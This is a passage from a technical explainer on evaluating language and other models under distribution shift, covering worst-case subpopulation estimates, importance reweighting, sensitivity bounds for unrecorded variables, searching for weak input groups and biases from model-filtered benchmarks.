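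Continuous attributes make direct measurement impossible, since there may be only one prompt with a given combination of length, language and date. The method of Li, Namkoong and Xia deals with both problems by first predicting the loss from the attributes and then averaging over the prompts with the worst predictions. The evaluator:

1. divides the labelled prompts into several equal parts, or folds, and sets one aside;
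2. uses the other folds to train a model that predicts the loss $\ell$ from the attributes $z$, and finds the cutoff $\hat c$ that only a share $\alpha$ of its predictions exceed;
3. applies the predictor $\hat\mu$ to the fold that was set aside, computes the tail average of the predictions, and corrects it with the labels in that fold;
4. repeats this with each fold in turn and averages the results.

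For a fold of $m$ prompts, the estimate is

$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i} \max(\hat\mu(z_i) - \eta,\, 0) \Big\} + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i:\, \hat\mu(z_i) \ge \hat c} \big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(z_i)\big) .$$

The second term is the correction, which statisticians call debiasing. Suppose a fold has 500 prompts, $\alpha$ is one fifth, and the cutoff selects 100 prompts with an average predicted error rate of 20%. If the model fails on 24 of them, the correction adds four points and the estimate is 24%. The evaluator uses some labels to decide which prompts look worst and different labels to measure how often the model fails on them, so chance failures in the first set don't inflate the estimate.

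The correction can't fix a poor choice of prompts. If the predictor misses the worst group, the estimate will be close to the error rate of a less bad group, so on average it will be too low for the worst one. A predictor that has learned nothing would pick a roughly random fifth of the travel questions, and the estimate would be about 7.8% instead of 22.5%. Before trusting a low estimate, the evaluator should check that the predictor beats a constant guess on held-out prompts.

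*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* estimates performance for given attributes in a related way, with a correction that uses an AI judge's scores. It also estimates the gap between two models directly from their results on the same prompts. An evaluator choosing between two models could then look for the mix with the worst gap, which may differ from the mix that is worst for either model.

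### What the sample size guarantees

Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that for large samples the estimate is approximately normal around the true worst case, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the evaluator can attach an ordinary confidence interval. The predictor's own error can shrink more slowly than this, but it must shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$. The result also requires that few prompts have predictions tied at the cutoff. With only a handful of topics there are many ties, so the direct calculation is better.

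They also give bounds for finite samples. One depends on the complexity of the predictor, which makes it useless for large neural networks. The other depends on how well the predictor does on held-out data, so it can apply to networks of any size. But one of its terms shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as many labels. Both bounds are proportional to $1/\alpha$. Both also contain an unspecified constant and a term for how far the best available predictor is from the truth, so they show what the error depends on but not how many labels to buy.

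The approximate standard error is more useful in practice. A worst-case estimate depends mostly on the prompts in the worst group, so it is much less precise than an average from the same labels. With 1,000 labels drawn at random from the travel assistant's traffic, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for the overall error rate and a little over 4 points for the error rate on the worst tenth.

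### Predicting which model will hold up

The best test of the method is whether a worst case computed on old data identifies the model that does best on new data. Li, Namkoong and Xia tried this with satellite images, which the models had to sort into 62 kinds of land use. They compared three conventional image classifiers with one based on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They chose a version of the CLIP model that was about as accurate as the others on older images. They computed worst cases from 11,483 of those images, using location, date, cloud cover and other recorded details as attributes, and then checked the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

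| Model | Loss, older images | Loss, newer images | Loss, newer images of Africa | Accuracy, newer images | Accuracy, newer images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, standard training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 53% | 31% |

On the older images, the DenseNet with invariant training, which penalises features that work differently in different places, had a lower average loss than the CLIP-based model. But the CLIP-based model had a lower estimated worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as the subpopulations got smaller. Consistent with the worst-case estimates, it also did better on the newer images, especially in Africa, where every model was least accurate.

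This is only one correct pick among four models, on image data, and earlier work had already suggested that CLIP was robust. The choice of loss also matters, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. The CLIP-based model's advantage is much larger in cross-entropy than in accuracy, where it leads by 3 to 5 points overall and 5 to 7 in Africa, so the worst-case loss probably reflected overconfidence in part. The experiment supports using worst cases to choose between models with similar averages, but the size of the worst-case loss on old images does not predict the loss on new ones.

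The results also depended on the choice of attributes. When Li, Namkoong and Xia added the correct land-use label to the attributes, so that the mix of land uses could shift too, the worst-case performance of all four models became much worse.

### Evidence from language-model benchmarks

No comparable study has tested whether worst-case reweighting predicts how language models will perform later. There is more evidence on how much reweighting changes their scores and rankings.

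The simplest approach is to try a few sets of weights. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested small open models on four datasets under six sets of weights. One version of Google's Gemma 4 scored highest under four of them, including those that favoured mathematics. A different version, prompted with worked examples, scored highest when the datasets counted equally or when TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, counted most. The paper warns against treating small gaps between weighted scores as decisive without a paired statistical test.

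Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that models tend to fail on the same prompts, so a benchmark with many similar prompts in effect counts one weakness many times. When they grouped prompts by which models got them right and reweighted the prompts accordingly, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. The study used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

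They also drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the individual prompts. Scores moved by up to 10%, and the top two models on ANLI, a test of logical inference, swapped places about half the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because statisticians use the same procedure, called the Bayesian bootstrap, to estimate sampling error. With ANLI's 1,200 prompts, sampling error alone would produce swings of up to about 10% over 100,000 draws. The frequent swaps show that the top two models were practically tied, which would be true even if the mix of prompts never changed.

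The attempt to explain the shared failures is more useful for choosing attributes. On ANLI, prompts had similar results when people had given similar reasons for a model's mistake, for example that it couldn't add up losses, but prompts with similar wording did not have especially similar results. An evaluator who divides such prompts by subject matter may therefore miss the attribute that matters, in this case whether a prompt requires arithmetic.

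In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) used 36 models to examine 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped questions on which a model behaves similarly and measured how evenly its performance is spread across the groups, using a score from 0 to 1 called HARMONY. They then removed near-duplicate questions to rebalance each benchmark. Model scores stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Some of this difference comes from the design, since they removed between 5% and 50% of the questions, with the largest cuts to benchmarks with low HARMONY.

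HARMONY also can't replace a worst-case measure. The travel assistant's HARMONY score is 0.74. If the assistant got every insurance claim wrong instead of 40% of them, the error rate in the worst tenth of traffic would double to 60%, but HARMONY would rise to 0.79. The formula gives almost no weight to a topic far from the average, so the extra insurance errors barely lower the score, while the drop in the average raises it by bringing the average closer to the result for visas. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting HARMONY as a supplement to results for each group, which an audit needs anyway.

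The most direct use of worst-case reweighting on language models is in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses votes from LMArena, a site where people enter a prompt, compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Its shift set allows up to a share $\rho$ of the votes to move from some languages to others. For small $\rho$, the worst case for any average is easy to compute, because the votes move from the best group to the worst. If 5% of the travel assistant's traffic moved from bookings to insurance claims, its error rate would rise by 0.05 × 38 = 1.9 points, to 9.7%.

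Khalaf and colleagues used 37,109 votes on 23 models from mid-2025, with prompts in four languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on the pooled votes, 71% of which were on English prompts. For each language, they computed Gemini's win rate against whichever rival did best against it. This guaranteed win rate can't exceed 50%, because the rival could be an identical model.

| Language | Votes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mixture of four models |
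|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 33.3% | 43.9% |

The last column shows a policy that picks at random among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, with probabilities that maximise the guaranteed win rate in the worst language. It loses about four points in English and Polish but gains 11 in Chinese and 15 in Russian.

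The low figures for Russian and Chinese may be mostly chance. The votes are spread over 253 pairs of models, with an average of only 14 Russian and 10 Chinese votes per pair. Even if all 23 models were equally good, a model's lowest win rate against the other 22 would average about 28% in Russian and 25% in Chinese, which is no higher than Gemini's actual results. The mixture still did better than Gemini in the worst language on votes that Khalaf and colleagues held out, which suggests that some of the difference is real. But a mixture combines votes on several models, so bad luck in any one pairing affects it less, and it would probably have had some advantage even if language made no difference.

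Khalaf and colleagues also report that for the five most disputed pairs of models, two voters from different language groups would have a 42% to 47% chance of belonging to groups with opposite preferences. In one of these pairs, English speakers preferred the thinking version of Claude Opus 4 and the other three groups preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the preference among Chinese speakers is based on five votes. To show that a model is worse in a particular language, an evaluator would have to deliberately collect enough labels in that language, as the labelling designs for several possible mixes do.

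## Keeping the worst case plausible and allowing for unrecorded variables

Estimates from worst-case reweighting can be too pessimistic when the shift set includes changes that could not happen, and too optimistic when the deployment differs from the test set in ways nobody recorded.

### Holding some variables fixed

Suppose the support assistant's requests come equally from its website and from phones, where customers write shorter and vaguer messages.

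| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Billing, website | 40% | 2% |
| Billing, phone | 40% | 8% |
| Technical, website | 10% | 12% |
| Technical, phone | 10% | 28% |

The overall failure rate is 8%. The company expects phone use to grow but has no reason to think that customers will ask about different things. The worst fifth of this traffic contains only technical requests and has a failure rate of 20%. That figure is useless to the company because it describes a deployment with no billing questions.

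Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, have the evaluator declare which variables may change and which stay fixed. The worst subpopulation must then have the same distribution of the fixed variables as the full sample. To find it, the evaluator takes the worst share $\alpha$ of requests separately within each value $z$ of the fixed variables, and averages the results using the original shares:

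$$\sum_z p(z)\, W_\alpha(z) ,$$

where $W_\alpha(z)$ is the tail average from the unconstrained method, computed only on requests with value $z$. With topic fixed, the worst fifth of billing requests and the worst fifth of technical requests all come from phones. The worst case is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 28, or 12%, which is the failure rate if every customer switched to a phone.

The two-stage estimator still works, but it needs a separate cutoff for each value of the fixed variables. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the predictor may smooth over a small group with a high loss, which makes the estimate too low when $\alpha$ is small.

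In their medical example, a model diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of emergency patients at one hospital. Doctors order a particular laboratory test more often for patients they are worried about, so the model can learn from the order itself. Another hospital might order the test more freely for similar patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore let test orders change and held the patients' demographics and disease status fixed. When they let all the patients' features shift instead, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution.

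The method was checked at a second hospital with similar patients, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation had the same 23% ordering rate when it made up 39% of the sample. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which fell well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

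This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two hospitals in the same network, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the 39%. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate.

The composition of the worst subpopulations may be more useful than the accuracy figure. As these subpopulations got smaller, the link between having sepsis and getting the test weakened. The developers could therefore warn hospitals that the model does worse where doctors test widely instead of selectively.

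### Describing a change with a few parameters

Fixing some variables doesn't make every change in the others realistic. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give a simplified example in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. With disease status fixed, in the worst subpopulation of any size below 27%, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do.

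They instead describe a change with a few parameters that shift the log-odds. A probability $p$ has log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and adding a number $\delta$ to the log-odds changes the probability but keeps it between 0 and 1. Adding 1 for every patient raises the testing rate from 27% to 50% among the healthy and from 73% to 88% among the sick, so sick patients are still tested more often. An evaluator who thinks the two groups could change differently can give each its own parameter and limit the difference between the two.

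For any given $\delta$, the evaluator can compute importance weights and reweight the old results. Searching for the worst $\delta$ this way is harder, because large weights make the estimates noisy and the search can get stuck. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the reference distribution:

$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

The vector $g$ contains the slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and the matrix $H$ contains the curvatures. Both are averages that the evaluator can estimate from the original sample without weights. Standard algorithms then quickly find the worst $\delta$ of a given length.

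For the support assistant, let $\delta$ be the change in the log-odds that a request comes from a phone. The slope is the covariance between failure and phone use within each topic, averaged over topics. It is 0.5 × 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 1.5 percentage points for billing and 0.5 × 0.5 × (28 − 12) = 4 points for technical requests, which average to 2. The curvature is zero because phones start at exactly half of the traffic, so the failure rate is approximately 8 + 2$\delta$ percent.

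When $\delta$ is 1, phones account for 73% of requests, and the approximation gives a rate of 10% when the true rate is 9.8%. When $\delta$ is 2, phones account for 88% of requests, and the approximation gives 12% when the true rate is 11.0%. A deployment would reach 12% only if it had no website users. The approximation is good for modest changes but too inaccurate to use for large ones.

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic pictures of faces. Their 31 parameters controlled how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick occurred in different groups. Across 100 simulated datasets, they compared the approximation with a direct search using importance weights.

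| | Approximation | Weighted search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy under the worst shift found | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| True accuracy under that shift | 87.4% | 88.9% |

The weighted search found shifts that were less harmful than those the approximation found, but it predicted more harm from them. Both methods searched the same parametric set, so the experiment compares ways of searching and does not test whether parametric shifts are more realistic than free reweighting. When Thams and colleagues used weighting only to evaluate the shifts that the approximation had found, it was just as accurate as the approximation. The weighted search went wrong because it favoured shifts whose estimated harm was high by chance. Splitting the data, as in the two-stage estimator, avoids most of this error.

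### Bounds on the weights that are too wide

Another way to define a shift set is to put the same limits on every importance weight, such as 1/5 and 5. This set, called a box, is simple to state but doesn't use anything the evaluator knows about which weights are large.

The travel assistant's error rates range from 2% on bookings to 40% on insurance claims. Suppose the highest tolerable error rate is 15%. A large unlabelled sample of the company's new traffic contains 50% bookings, 30% luggage, 10% refunds, 5% visas and 5% insurance claims, which gives an expected error rate of 6.5%. A box from 1/5 to 5 allows the worst sixth of the old traffic to grow fivefold, which gives a worst case of 21.6%, so the company would reject an assistant that is well within its limit.

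The estimated weights may be somewhat wrong, but the company can still use them if it allows for the error. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes a box around the estimates, in which each true weight lies between a lower and an upper multiple of its estimate. If each true weight is within 20% of its estimate, the worst case is 7.4%.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters for systems that answer some questions automatically and pass the rest to a person. A method certifies a system if it can show that the system will answer at least a required share of new traffic with at most a permitted share of errors, and otherwise refuses. Across 1,024 simulated settings, a method using a wide box certified the system in none. A method given the true weights certified it in 583, and one that estimated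 the weights and allowed for the estimation error certified it in 8. None of these certificates was false. A method that made no allowance for error certified the system in all 1,024 settings, and statistical tests showed too many false certificates in 662 of them.

Estimating weights safely is therefore possible but takes a lot of data. In one setting, the method with known weights needed 16,384 samples to certify reliably, and the method with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, although Liu and colleagues note that other differences between the methods contribute to this gap. With about a million samples, the method with estimated weights certified less often as the number of strata grew, from every run with 4 strata to 72% of runs with 8 and none with 16.

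Refusing to certify a system can also be correct. Liu and colleagues calibrated two question-answering systems on Wikipedia passages and tried to certify them for news articles, requiring them to answer 60% of questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. The estimated-weight method refused certification in all 2,000 runs. Labels for the news questions later suggested that one system could answer only about 5% of them within the error limit, and the other about 21%.

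### Inputs that the sample doesn't contain

Every method above reuses the results in the test set, so none can show how a model handles a kind of input that the set lacks. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency-department records can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department.

Kinds of input that are present but very rare cause nearly the same problem. Suppose a new client's prompts make up 10% of deployed traffic, but only one in 100,000 of the old prompts resembled them. Their correct importance weight is about 10,000. A test set of 1,000 old prompts has a 99% chance of containing none like them. Every prompt in it then has a weight of 0.9, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is still 1,000 and doesn't reveal the gap.

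*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) generalizes this example. As the new traffic becomes more concentrated, the largest weight grows without limit, even though the overall difference between the two distributions stays the same. The paper also shows that weights learned from a limited sample can miss the concentrated group. A small estimated shift is therefore weak evidence that the true shift is small.

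### Bounding the effect of unrecorded variables

Even if the sample contains every kind of input, an evaluator can only reweight on variables they have recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two ways an important variable can be missing. It may not be in the text at all, such as the writer's expertise, or it may be in the text but not in the numerical summary that the evaluator uses to compute weights, such as the logical structure of a mathematics problem.

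They adapt a formula that Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived for estimates of cause and effect. Let $g$ be the loss predicted from the recorded variables and $w$ the importance weight computed from them. Let $g^*$ and $w^*$ be the same quantities computed with nothing left out. If the full set of variables satisfies covariate shift and overlap, the true deployed loss exceeds the reweighted estimate by exactly

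$$E\big[(g^* - g)(w^* - w)\big] = \rho \times C_Y\sigma \times C_D\nu ,$$

where the average is over the reference distribution. An unrecorded variable therefore biases the estimate only if it affects failure and also becomes more or less common in deployment.

The evaluator can estimate two of the terms from data:

- $\sigma$ is the prediction error, the typical distance between the actual loss and the loss predicted from the recorded variables.
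- $\nu$ is the overlap term, the square root of the average squared weight. The effective sample size is about $n/\nu^2$.

The other three are sensitivity parameters, which the old data cannot identify:

- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in loss that the unrecorded variables would explain.
- $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors, $g^* - g$ and $w^* - w$.

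Suppose the prediction error is 0.3, roughly the value for a model that fails on 10% of inputs when the recorded variables barely predict which ones. Let the overlap term be 1.1, both strengths 0.3, and the correlation 1, its maximum. The bound is 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.0297, so the evaluator adds 3.0 percentage points to the estimated loss. With both strengths at 0.3, the unrecorded variables explain 9% of the remaining variation in loss and increase the average squared weight by 9%.

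Lin and colleagues define $\rho$ as a squared correlation, but their bound requires the plain correlation, between −1 and 1, that Chernozhukov and colleagues use. The two are equal when the correlation is 1. If an evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.5, the correct addition in the example is 1.5 points, while the printed definition would give 0.7.

### Choosing the sensitivity parameters

To choose plausible strengths for an unrecorded variable, the evaluator can pretend that a recorded one is missing and measure how much difference it makes. This is called benchmarking. When the support assistant's mix moves from 80% billing and 20% technical to 60/40, its failure rate rises from 8% to 11%. Without a record of topic, the company would have predicted 8%, 3 points too low. Accounting for topic changes the predicted failure rate by a standard deviation of 6 points and the weights by a standard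 deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives the 3-point error (0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03). In the formula's terms, topic has a $C_Y$ of 0.22 and a $C_D$ of 0.5.

The company may suspect that an unrecorded variable matters, such as how experienced its customers are. If that variable is as strong as topic, and the correlation is 1, it could raise the worst case by another 3.3 points, to 14.3%. Using topic as a benchmark gives people a specific assumption to debate, but it can't prove that the unrecorded variable is no stronger than topic.

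An evaluator can also start from the highest acceptable failure rate and calculate how strong unrecorded variables would have to be to push the model over that limit, as Chernozhukov and colleagues do with their robustness value. In the example with a prediction error of 0.3, suppose the estimated failure rate is 10% and the limit is 15%. Unrecorded variables could push the model over the limit only if the product of their two strengths exceeded 0.05/(0.3 × 1.1), or about 0.15. If the two strengths were equal, each would have to exceed about 0.39.

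Limits on these averages are easier to defend than a box. A hidden variable that multiplies the weight of one prompt in a million by 100 violates almost any box, but it adds only about 0.01 to an average squared weight near 1.

Lin and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, using problems from the MATH benchmark as the reference set and altered versions of them as the deployment set. Some alterations changed only surface details such as the numbers, while others changed the reasoning required. Ordinary reweighting overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both kinds, and by more when the reasoning had changed.

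They computed weights from several representations of the text, including word lists and older language models. For the problems with changed reasoning, most of these representations missed the change that mattered, so they gave a $\nu^2$ close to 1, the value for two identical distributions. Overlap therefore looked excellent, with an effective sample size close to the full sample. Weights based on GPT-4.1's own representation gave a much larger $\nu^2$ and left less to be explained by omitted variables.

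The experiment doesn't show that an evaluator could have predicted the true performance, because Lin and colleagues increased the product $\rho C_Y C_D$ until the bound matched results they already had. When an estimate is too optimistic, some value will always match. Their training experiments suggest that no single value of the product is a safe default. When they trained small models to minimise the bound under different assumed products, the best product was about 0.8 for predicting the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech.

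### Checks an evaluator can run

True importance weights average 1 over the reference distribution, so an average of 0.9 in a large test sample suggests that about 10% of deployed traffic is missing from the sample. Software often rescales weights to average 1, which hides the problem, so the evaluator should check the average before rescaling.

Evaluators can cap very large weights, for example at 20. If the capped weights average 0.96, the cap has removed 4% of deployed traffic from the estimate. For a pass/fail measure, apart from sampling error, the true failure rate then lies between the capped estimate and that estimate plus 4 percentage points.

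The effective sample size should be computed on the same prompts that the claim covers. In one family of simulations, Liu and colleagues found that the overall effective sample size had almost no relation to the number of labels their method needed (a rank correlation of 0.03). A similar measure, computed only on the questions that the system would answer, had a correlation of 0.94. In a second family, that correlation was only 0.50, partly because many runs hit the limit on sample size.

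If some unlabelled new traffic is available, the evaluator can check how well the old sample covers it. For each new prompt, they find the most similar old prompt and flag the new one if the match is poor. Repeating this with old prompts held out from the sample shows how many flags to expect if the traffic had not changed. If the check flags 2% of held-out prompts and 9% of new ones, roughly 7% of the new traffic is probably of a kind missing from the old sample, and someone should read the flagged new prompts. This check can fail as the weights did on the altered mathematics problems, where old and new prompts looked alike but required different reasoning.

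Only labels from the new setting can reveal that kind of change. Suppose the company labels 200 random requests from a pilot with the 60/40 mix and finds 36 failures, or 18%, where reweighting predicted 11%. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Unrecorded variables could account for all 7 points only if $\rho C_Y C_D$ were about 0.24, roughly twice the benchmark from topic. The failure rates themselves may also have changed, for instance because the product did, and the company can't tell from the overall rate which explanation is right. Either way, it should stop relying on the old grades for this deployment and label more of the new requests. A close match would have been weaker evidence, because 200 labels aren't enough to reliably detect a gap of less than about 5 points.

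## Searching for inputs on which the model fails

Reweighting can't reveal a weakness on inputs that the test set lacks. An evaluator can look for such weaknesses by choosing inputs on which the model seems likely to fail (adversarial selection), as debug testers do with ordinary software.

The evaluator repeatedly proposes a group of inputs, such as refund requests involving two currencies, grades the model's outputs on a few of them, and shifts the search towards groups on which the model seems weak.

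### Proposing groups to test

People who know the subject can often predict which kinds of input a model is likely to fail on before any testing. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that practitioners often build suites of only 10 to 50 cases, chosen to cover known problem areas. But experts test where they expect failures, and a language model may also fail on inputs that people find easy.

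Automated searches usually rely on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts are close together. *EvalTree* (2025) uses a language model to describe the capability that each question in an existing benchmark tests. It then clusters the embeddings of these descriptions into a tree, from broad capabilities down to single questions. The evaluator computes the evaluated model's accuracy at every node and follows the branches where accuracy is low.

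Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, go beyond the benchmark by having a language model write new questions. It writes either on a topic unlike those tried so far or close variants of an earlier question. To choose which question to vary next, the search scores each one by

$$\frac{E}{n} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of variants tried, $E$ is the number that the model failed, $N$ is the total number of variants tried for all the questions being compared, and $\beta$ sets how much the search favours questions it has rarely varied. Suppose the model has failed 6 of 10 variants of a question about dates and 1 of 2 variants of a question about units. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the scores are 0.85 and 1.06, so the search tries units next. If the model then passes eight more variants on units, the scores become 0.87 and 0.37, and the search returns to dates.

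Huang and colleagues use only questions with checkable answers, since a wrong answer key would look like a model failure. They embed each failed question together with a description of the error, so that questions on different topics can fall into one group if the tested model made the same kind of mistake on them. A language model then finds where each group ends by comparing failures at the group's edge with the most similar questions that the tested model got right.

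In separate searches that started from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, failed 68% of the questions, and Grok 4.1 Fast failed 47%. Neither figure estimates how often the model fails in use. The two figures aren't fairly comparable, because each search followed its model's weaknesses and so produced different questions.

When an annotator has to confirm which errors belong together, labeling only the uncertain ones can reduce the number of labels needed. Zhang, Wald and colleagues tried this on errors in detecting toxic comments in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025). For several groups, they needed only 2% to 10% of the available group labels to identify the members with competitive accuracy.

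### Checking a suspected weak group

A search will report weak groups even if the model has none, because it keeps the groups in which failures happened to cluster. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) ran a standard search on two public benchmarks and found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on one and 85% to 93% on the other. The paper's own procedure rechecks candidate descriptions on held-out data, and it confirmed none of those it tested on either benchmark. In a related analysis of 34 candidates, one passed an uncorrected 5% significance test, and chance alone would produce one or two. Its effect shrank from −0.36 to −0.05 on the held-out data.

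A group of inputs can also look convincing to a person without reflecting a real weakness in the model. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs in which an image-recognition model had missed an object to 15 people. Two search algorithms produced some of the groups, and the others were random samples of the model's errors. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers tested each description on other photographs that fitted it. Descriptions based on the algorithms' groups were right more often than those based on random errors. But the number of photographs in a group that matched a description did not predict whether the description was right, and different people often described the same group differently.

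A search collects the failures that share a feature and leaves out the successes that share it too. If a group of failures contains 20 photographs of snowy streets, the model may still do well on most snowy streets. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same point about text and recommends using the search to generate hypotheses, then testing each one by collecting every example that fits its description.

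An evaluator who finds a group of inputs on which the model seems to fail should write down a description of the group, collect new inputs that fit it, and grade a random sample of them. This gives the failure rate within the group, but estimating the group's share of traffic requires a random sample of traffic. Suppose a support assistant fails on 35% of refund requests involving two currencies, and 6 of 2,000 randomly sampled requests are of this kind. The group is then about 0.3% of traffic, and its failures affect roughly one request in a thousand.

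Without that second sample, adversarially selected prompts can show that a failure exists but not how common it is. They can also mislead about trends, as OpenAI's challenging prompts did.

### Filtering test items with models

When most models do well on a set of questions, benchmark makers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong. This adversarial selection makes the benchmark harder, but it can also distort comparisons between models.

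Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models. Their method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and discards the items that most of the classifiers get right. On MNLI, a test of logical inference, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

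The ranking of models depended on which model did the filtering. A model that shared its pretrained base with the filter usually fell several places and never rose, even though Phang and colleagues had fine-tuned the two copies separately. Stronger filters also kept more of the items on which human annotators disagreed. The researchers couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

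*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows that when a panel of models filters a benchmark, part of the penalty for being on the panel follows from arithmetic. Suppose the benchmark keeps a question if fewer than half of four models solve it. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three solves the question, and the benchmark then keeps the question only if A gets it wrong. A's vote can therefore never raise its score, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

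Li measured this penalty by replaying old results with random panels. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, it was 4.07 percentage points with 8 models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, it fell from 6.48 points with 8 models to 1.03 with 64. About a third of the penalty on BigCodeBench remained when Li scored the same models on a second prompt format that was not used in the filtering. Models related to the panel's members were also penalized, but less. When one family of models made up half of an eight-model panel, the family's other models scored about 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

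MMLU-Pro, a published benchmark, shows a similar pattern. It excludes MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. On the remaining MMLU questions, five of those eight models scored on average 1.68 points lower than other models of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower, while Yi-6B scored slightly higher than expected. When Li added 79 models derived from the eight to the comparison, 36 pairs of models clearly changed order. In every pair, the model that fell behind was derived from the Llama 2 family, which accounted for four of the eight models used for filtering. Among models unrelated to those eight, changes of order were no more common than expected by chance, except among models that scored close to guessing. A later human review also removed questions from MMLU-Pro, so filtering by the eight models may not explain the whole pattern.

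In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) directly measured how filtering collects wrong answer keys, though in image data. The study used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. By Guo's formula, this filter kept about 21% of the mislabelled images and 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones, so a mislabelled image was about 12 times as likely to be kept.

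Careful review can remove much of this problem. People selected the images in ImageNet-A from those a classifier had failed on, and Guo found wrong labels on only about 10% of them. The evidence from text is mixed. Questions for the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam had to stump leading models and then pass two rounds of expert review, according to the research group Epoch AI. The research organisation FutureHouse still judged about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers later estimated 18%.

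Someone choosing between two models should check whether either of them, or a closely related model, helped to filter the test. Li recommends that benchmark makers name the panel of models that filtered the test, keep its votes, and report its members' scores separately from other models' scores.

### Betting against a model's claim to be sound

A search that changes direction after every result also violates the assumption, made by ordinary significance tests, that the auditor fixed the sampling plan and the number of tests in advance. Zhou and colleagues replace these tests with a betting score that remains valid however the auditor searches and whenever they stop.

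The model's claim is that it has no failure mode, meaning no group that makes up at least a stated share of the reference distribution and on which its accuracy is below a required level. The auditor bets against this claim. At each step they choose a group that they suspect, draw a random input from it, grade the output, and multiply their score by

$$\frac{\text{probability of the result at the suspected accuracy}}{\text{probability of the result at the required accuracy}} .$$

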